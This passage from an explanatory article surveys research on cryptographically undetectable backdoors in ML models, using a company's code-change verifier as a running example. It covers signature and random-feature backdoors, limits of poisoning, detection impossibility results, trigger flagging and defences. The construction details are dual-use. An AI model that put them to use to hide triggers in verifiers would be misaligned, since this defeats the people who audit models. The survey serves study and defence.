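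Suppose the company had the clean original and could run both versions on as many changes as it liked. The two versions differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so finding a difference means forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method can find even one such input without the secret key. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, and most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

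This defeats every method that looks for differences in output, including the Zest signatures and the "mystery shopping" test described earlier, unless the test set happens to include a triggered input. Reading the backdoored model's weights doesn't help anyone find a triggered input either.

However, it may reveal that there is a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to disguise the signature check. Using the backdoor can also expose it if a clean verifier on a panel rejects the harmful change. But even then, the company couldn't make new triggered inputs to test its other verifiers.

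Further fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent never changes it. But a company that tried to fine-tune such a verifier would find that it learned nothing, which might reveal what the trainer had done.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main backdoor stays hidden even from someone who reads all the weights and the training data. It works on random-feature models, a simple kind of network in which only the last layer learns. The earlier layer computes a set of features from the input *x*:

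φᵢ(*x*) = cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

where *g*ᵢ is a list of random numbers and *b*ᵢ is a random shift. Training chooses a weight *w*ᵢ for each feature, and the verdict is "accept" if the sum of all the *w*ᵢφᵢ(*x*) is positive.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret key *k* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

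φᵢ(*x* + *k*) = cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ) + 2π*g*ᵢ · *k*) ≈ −φᵢ(*x*)

Every feature changes sign, so the sum does too, and "reject" becomes "accept". The trainer does everything else honestly, on exactly the data the client specified.

The doctored numbers look like ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling them apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. If *h* is an honestly trained model and *h̃* a backdoored one, then for any efficient detector *A*

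| Pr[*A* flags *h̃*] − Pr[*A* flags *h*] | ≈ 0

So a detector that flags 60% of the backdoored models must also flag about 60% of the honest ones.

This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature backdoor. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can subtract one from the other to get *k*, then use *k* on any input. But stealing the key may not be useful, because Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without it can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those it provides.

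### Who chooses the seed

Replay doesn't expose this backdoor if the auditor uses the trainer's random numbers, because an exact rerun produces the same backdoored model. A zero-knowledge proof of training has the same gap unless it also covers where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to close it:

- The client supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that it generated them properly.
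- Several servers generate them together, and at least one of the servers is honest.

Computing the seed from the training data, as Choi and colleagues do, should also work. The trainer could then try only about four billion seeds, far too few to plant this backdoor. If each feature had a 1 in 10 chance of lining up with a particular key by accident, all 500 features of a small model would line up once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts. The auditor should also use its own program to turn the seed into random numbers, because a program the trainer had tampered with could output manipulated numbers even from a correctly computed seed.

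Using a new seed for fine-tuning can't undo tampering with the base model's random numbers. However, Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the random starting weights could survive ordinary training, which changes every layer, whereas random-feature models never update their first layer.

They also warn that these remedies suit a provider who supplies only computing power. The company in the earlier example hired its trainer for expertise, so the trainer may also choose the model's design and settings, which an independent seed does not restrict.

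### Larger networks and language models

Random-feature models are very different from the language models used as judges. Several teams have since tried to extend the proofs to more realistic networks, with mixed success.

Kalavasis and others (2024) convert a network into a circuit of logic gates, add a backdoor, and convert the result back into a network. They hide the backdoor with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes this as mainly a theoretical contribution. The method covers language models, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues it is far from practical, and even the "honest" models in the proof have to contain scrambled circuits, so the proof doesn't cover an ordinary language model.

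Draguns and others (2024) build cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. No efficient search can trigger the hidden behaviour without the key, even with full access to the weights. Such a backdoor would defeat the trigger searches that did well in the TrojAI programme. But Eggen and colleagues note that the method doesn't fully hide that the backdoor exists, so someone who examined the weights might still notice it.

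Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest kind of hiding, which holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. Their networks can be deep, but the first layer has to be a random matrix *A* that training never changes and that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. The trainer picks a secret pattern *z* of +1s and −1s and draws *A* so that *Az* is almost zero. Then

*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*

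so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for *x* and *x* + *z*, and the network gives almost the same output for both. In one test with *n* = 100 and *m* = 10, the secret pattern gave an *Az* of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best pattern that three search methods found without the secret gave 0.03.

This result still gives an attacker only limited help against a verifier. The attacker can make two very different inputs get the same score, but the second input is always the first plus a fixed pattern, so the attacker can't choose any harmful change they like and get it accepted. The proof that nobody else can find such pairs also requires that the later layers never compress their input much, but an accept/reject verifier has to compress heavily because its final output is only one or two numbers.

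The guarantee is also weak unless the first layer compresses its input heavily, because the upper bound on a detector's advantage is √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration on pictures of clothing used *m* = 256 and *n* = 784. The bound is then about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little for a network of that size.

Two other teams built backdoors for the kinds of image classifier that people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that its backdoored classifiers are hard to tell from a clean version, but as Eggen and colleagues point out, the clean version is the original model with random noise added to its weights. An auditor with a hash of the original could see that someone had changed the model. Eggen and colleagues' own backdoor changes only the network's final layer,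 and none of the five defences they tried could disable it without ruining the model. They conjecture, but don't prove, that nobody can detect it in practice.

These results show that passing every known test is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. They do not show that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinarily trained language model from everyone who can read its weights.

### Why it is harder to fool a check of the training

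The proofs of undetectability apply to a detector that receives a finished model and must decide whether it was trained honestly. An auditor who checks the training has more evidence. For example, a trainer who adds a signature check must depart from the declared procedure, so an exact replay of that procedure would produce different weights. The auditor can detect this mismatch without finding the trigger or understanding the change.

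The table compares the backdoors. The last column is an inference, because none of these teams tested their backdoor against a replay.

| Backdoor | Models covered | What stays hidden in the finished model | Main assumption | What could expose or prevent it during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, by Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | The triggered inputs | One-way functions exist | An exact replay |
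| Random features, by Goldwasser and colleagues | Cosine networks with one hidden layer | Whether there is a backdoor | Lattice problems are hard | A seed the trainer didn't choose |
| Obfuscated network, by Kalavasis and others | Networks that contain scrambled circuits | Whether there is a backdoor | Secure obfuscation exists | A replay that includes the scrambling, with an independent seed |
| Built-in cryptography, by Draguns and others | Transformers | The triggered inputs | The built-in cryptography is secure | An exact replay |
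| Random first layer, by Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Whether there is a backdoor | None for hiding it, but lattice problems must be hard to stop others from exploiting it | A seed the trainer didn't choose |

This advantage depends on a thorough replay with complete records. Even then, the replay would not detect poison in the declared data, so it matters whether poisoned data alone could produce one of these backdoors.

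### Whether poisoned data is enough

Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoning could produce an undetectable backdoor, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces in a model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a narrower result about the trigger rule, the test that decides whether an input activates the backdoor.

An attacker who poisons data teaches the model the trigger rule through labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. Poisoning therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, as a signature check should be.

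Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models told triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products, and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. Both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

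This means that annotators and others who can only poison data can't use label changes alone to give the company's verifier a trigger that nobody else can work out or produce. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who also designs the training inputs around a secret key, but Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic secrecy this way.

The proof assumes that the defender already has plenty of triggered inputs, correctly labelled as triggers. A company that suspects nothing has none, so the result doesn't mean that poisoning is easy to detect. Kaneko also tested a defender who had only the backdoored model and used an existing trigger search to find likely examples. This worked when up to eight secret phrases had to appear together, although it usually needed more examples than when the labels were correct. With ten phrases, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.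 An attacker can therefore make a trigger hard to find without any cryptography.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether a detector could work against every kind of poisoning. They treat detection as a choice between two explanations of the training data. Either all *N* examples came from an honest source *P*₀, or the attacker replaced some of them with examples from another source *P*ᵦ. The detector's error is

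error = ½ × (false alarm rate) + ½ × (share of poisoned cases missed)

so guessing gives 0.5. A universal detector has to keep its error below some limit α for every possible pair of sources, provided that the two sources are different enough. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much they may overlap.

Pichler and colleagues prove that no universal detector beats guessing when there are infinitely many possible training examples. This is true even if the detector sees the whole training set and knows the honest source perfectly. A detector that sees only the finished model can't do better, because the model contains no more information about the poisoning than the data does. If there are |*X*| possible examples, a universal detector can exist only if

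*N* ≥ ½ log 2α + √( ¼(log 2α)² + (β|*X*| − 1) log(1/2α) )

To see why, suppose honest examples are drawn uniformly from a huge list of possibilities, and the attacker draws only from a secret tenth of it. Every poisoned example could have been an honest one, so the only clue is that the attacker's examples repeat sooner. Seeing those repeats takes roughly as many examples as the square root of the size of the secret tenth.

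For text, that number is impractically large. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages. If β is 0.1 and the permitted error is 5%, a universal detector would need about 5 × 10³⁹ training examples.

The result is less discouraging than it sounds because it concerns universal detectors, which have to work without knowing anything about the attack. The definition also counts any sufficiently different source as poisoned, whether or not it causes wrong verdicts. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific situations.

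If competent engineers would never label a harmful change "accept", the 300 mislabelled changes could not have come from the honest source, so the overlap is zero and the impossibility proof does not apply to the company's verifier. The company would still have to pay someone to check the labels, and that person would have to recognise every harmful change.

### Flagging a trigger as it arrives

A company that can't tell whether its verifier has a backdoor might still notice when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study this as a game:

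1. The attacker chooses a clean model *f* from an agreed class of models, and a source of ordinary inputs.
2. A random draw from that source picks the trigger *x*\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different verdict from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, with equal probability.
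5. The defender can examine the model in full, and has to decide whether the input is a trigger.

The random draw in the second step makes defence possible. If the attacker chose the trigger, it could take two equally plausible models that disagree on one input and call either one clean. The defender could not tell which verdict was wrong.

A defender with unlimited computing power can test whether an input triggers a backdoor. The defender uses the suspect model to label a small random sample of ordinary inputs, trains a new model on those labels, and repeats this many times with fresh samples. Most of the samples won't contain any input on which the backdoor changes the verdict. If most of the new models disagree with the suspect model about the input being tested, the defender flags that input.

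The defender's chance of being right is then about

1 − *c* × *d* × ε

where *c* is a constant and *d* is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how complicated its models can be. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible combination of verdicts. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 and a backdoor that affects 1 input in 100,000, Christiano and colleagues' proof gives samples of about 20,000 inputs and a success rate above 99.8%. Rarer triggers are easier to flag in this game because they are less likely to contaminate the samples.

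The guarantee is much weaker for large models, because the VC dimension of a neural network is usually at least comparable to its number of parameters. For a verifier with 7 billion parameters, the guarantee holds only if the backdoor affects far fewer than 1 in 7 billion ordinary inputs. The trigger comment that appears in 1 change per million would be much too common. The method might still work in practice, since neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than this theory requires, but nobody has shown that it does.

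Defending against backdoors is harder when the defender has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues show that any class of models that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn. With decision trees on uniformly random inputs, for example, flagging a trigger takes no longer than running the tree once.

But for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, which can represent neural networks, they prove that no efficient defence exists if secure obfuscation does. The attacker changes the circuit's verdict on a single input, then scrambles the circuit to hide where the change is. Even when given the triggered input, the defender does only negligibly better than guessing. Like the result from Kalavasis and others, this one applies to deliberately scrambled models, not to models produced by ordinary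 training.

A real attacker would also choose the trigger deliberately, not at random. The dishonest trainer can pick a comment that suits the attack, and the positive results don't cover that case. However, the company can ask an engineer or an independently trained verifier about the suspicious change, whereas the defender in the game can learn only from the suspect model's own verdicts.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

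If a company can't rule out a backdoor, it can try to make it harmless. The 2022 paper includes one method, smoothing, which averages the model's verdicts over many slightly altered copies of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that smoothing works if the attacker can change the input only a little and the correct verdict rarely changes between similar inputs. An attacker who knows how much the defender alters the input can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, or also corrupt the verdicts on all the similar inputs.

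Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by asking the model about ordinary inputs that may be nothing like the suspicious one. They illustrate the idea with a faulty program *P* that adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and calculates

(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

using *P* for each of the three steps. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), whatever *x* and *y* are. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certain to be right after enough repetitions. An attacker who made *P* fail on one particular sum gains nothing, because the user never has to ask *P* for that sum directly.

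The same approach can clean up a model's verdicts if the correct verdicts follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it can correct scores one at a time when the correct scores are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. They also show how to produce an entire clean model when the correct verdicts are close to a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Neither method requires access to the weights, and the proofs rely on assumptions about the task, not about how the attacker built the backdoor.

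The cleaned-up verdicts are guaranteed to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, though any individual verdict may be wrong. This guarantee is much stronger than the evidence for merging two judges' weights.

Most verifiers' tasks, however, don't have such a simple structure. A fraud score that adds up a few dozen measurements might be close enough to linear. But nobody knows a similar formula for whether a code change is safe, and changing one character can make safe code harmful. The company therefore couldn't work out the right verdict on a suspicious change by combining verdicts on random ones, as the user does with the faulty adding program.
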